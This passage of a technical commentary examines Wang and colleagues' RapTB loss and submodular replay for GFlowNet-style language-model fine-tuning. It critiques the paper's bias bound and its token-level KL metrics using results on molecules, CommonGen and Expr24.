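The borrowed credit introduces a bias. If the policy matches the target exactly, every δ is zero, but the prefix "8 × 2" still has an error of −4.8 in the new term. Wang and colleagues bound the effect by comparing this exact policy with one that minimises RapTB. The exact policy has a RapTB loss of η·L_aux, where L_aux is the value of the prefix term for that policy. The minimising policy can't have a higher total loss, so its trajectory balance loss is at most η·L_aux, which shrinks to zero as η does.

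The bound can be loose in practice. If L_aux were 4.8², or about 23, and η were 0.25, as in the experiments, it would allow a typical residual of 2.4, which means probabilities wrong by a factor of about 11. The argument also concerns the minimum of the full loss, but training doesn't follow that loss's full gradient because it treats the stopping probabilities as constants.

### Submodular replay

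Submodular replay changes which texts the buffer keeps. After each batch, it combines the old buffer with the new texts and selects a set B of fixed size that scores well on

Σ_{x in B} q(x) + λ_div · Σ_v max_{x in B} sim(v, x) + λ_len · Σ_i log(1 + c_i)

Here q(x) combines reward and validity. The second sum runs over all candidates v and measures how similar each is to the nearest text in the buffer. In the third, c_i is the number of buffer texts in length group i.

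A function is submodular if adding an item increases it by less when the set already contains more items. The first text in a length group adds log 2, or 0.69, to the last sum, while the tenth adds 0.10. A near-copy of a text already in the buffer adds little to the second sum. The method builds the buffer by repeatedly adding the text with the largest gain, which takes about 10 milliseconds per update.

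### Molecules and sentences

In the molecule results, the buffer seems to matter more than the loss. Validity is a percentage, while drug-likeness and structural variety are measured on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Training | Valid | Drug-likeness | Structural variety | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB, ranked replay | 99.8 | 0.717 | 0.807 | 3.1 |
| SubTB, ranked replay | 32.8 | 0.755 | 0.836 | 8.4 |
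| RapTB, ranked replay | 99.6 | 0.740 | 0.860 | 6.1 |
| TB, submodular replay | 99.6 | 0.842 | 0.889 | 6.6 |
| RapTB, submodular replay | 98.8 | 0.844 | 0.898 | 7.4 |

With submodular replay, ordinary trajectory balance almost matches RapTB. It's less clear which part of the replay rule helps. A version based only on reward still raised RapTB's drug-likeness from 0.740 to 0.878 and its structural variety from 0.860 to 0.884. Ranked replay also selects for reward, so some other difference between the two buffers may explain part of the gain.

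When the limit was 15 tokens, only 1% of the valid molecules from trajectory balance had more than 10 tokens, compared with 57% for RapTB and 70% for RapTB with submodular replay. Without samples from the target distribution, we can't tell which of these percentages matches it.

CommonGen asks a model to write a sentence using given words, such as "cat", "pet" and "couch". Wang and colleagues used only 10 sets of words and drew 320 sentences for each. The last column compares the trained model's log-probability of stopping to the reference model's.

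| Training | BLEU-4 | Tokens | Change in stopping log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB | 6.0 | 13.9 | −1.3 |
| SubTB | 24.4 | 20.0 | −28.3 |
| RapTB | 11.8 | 15.6 | −0.9 |
| RapTB, submodular replay | 33.2 | 11.8 | +4.9 |

The model trained with subtrajectory balance always ran to the 20-token limit, so its stopping problem isn't limited to arithmetic. RapTB without submodular replay stayed closest to the reference model's stopping behaviour. Adding submodular replay made the model about 130 times as likely as the reference model to stop at the chosen point, though its sentences were shorter and cleaner. Its high BLEU score is weaker evidence of quality because the training reward included BLEU.

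### Expr24 and its list of correct answers

Expr24 is best for measuring coverage because it comes with a full list of correct expressions. The table adds RapTB and submodular replay to the earlier comparison of replay rules. It shows the number of distinct correct expressions among 6,400 samples, with accuracy in brackets.

| Replay rule | TB | RapTB |
|---|---|---|
| Highest reward | 5 (100%) | 247 (99.1%) |
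| Two-tier | 104 (99.9%) | 129 (99.2%) |
| Submodular | 642 (99.6%) | 1,337 (99.4%) |
| Drawn from the full list | 5,198 (91.9%) | 5,221 (94.5%) |

RapTB found 47 times as many expressions as trajectory balance with ranked replay, twice as many with submodular replay, and almost the same number when training drew on the full list of answers. RapTB helps most when the replay buffer is narrow. Neither RapTB nor submodular replay comes close to matching the results of training on the full list.

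Even the last row doesn't show that the model covers the whole list. The denominator of the coverage score is 6,400, the number of samples. The list must be much longer, because 6,400 independent uniform draws from a list of 6,400 expressions would produce only about 4,000 different ones.

Wang and colleagues also report forward and reverse KL for this task, but they compute both from the frequency of each token at each position, and only among correct answers. Subtrajectory balance with submodular replay therefore scores better than RapTB (0.29 and 0.15, compared with 0.62 and 0.17), although only 6% of its expressions are correct. The comparison also weights every correct expression equally. If the training reward included the reference model, as in the paper's general formula, the target would favour some correct expressions over others.

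These token frequencies can match the target exactly even when half the answers are missing. Suppose the target contains the six orders of 7 + 8 + 9 in equal shares, and a model generates only 7 + 8 + 9, 8 + 9 + 7 and 9 + 7 + 8, equally often. Each digit appears a third of the time in each position, just as in the target. Both token-level divergences are therefore zero, but the forward KL over whole expressions is infinite.
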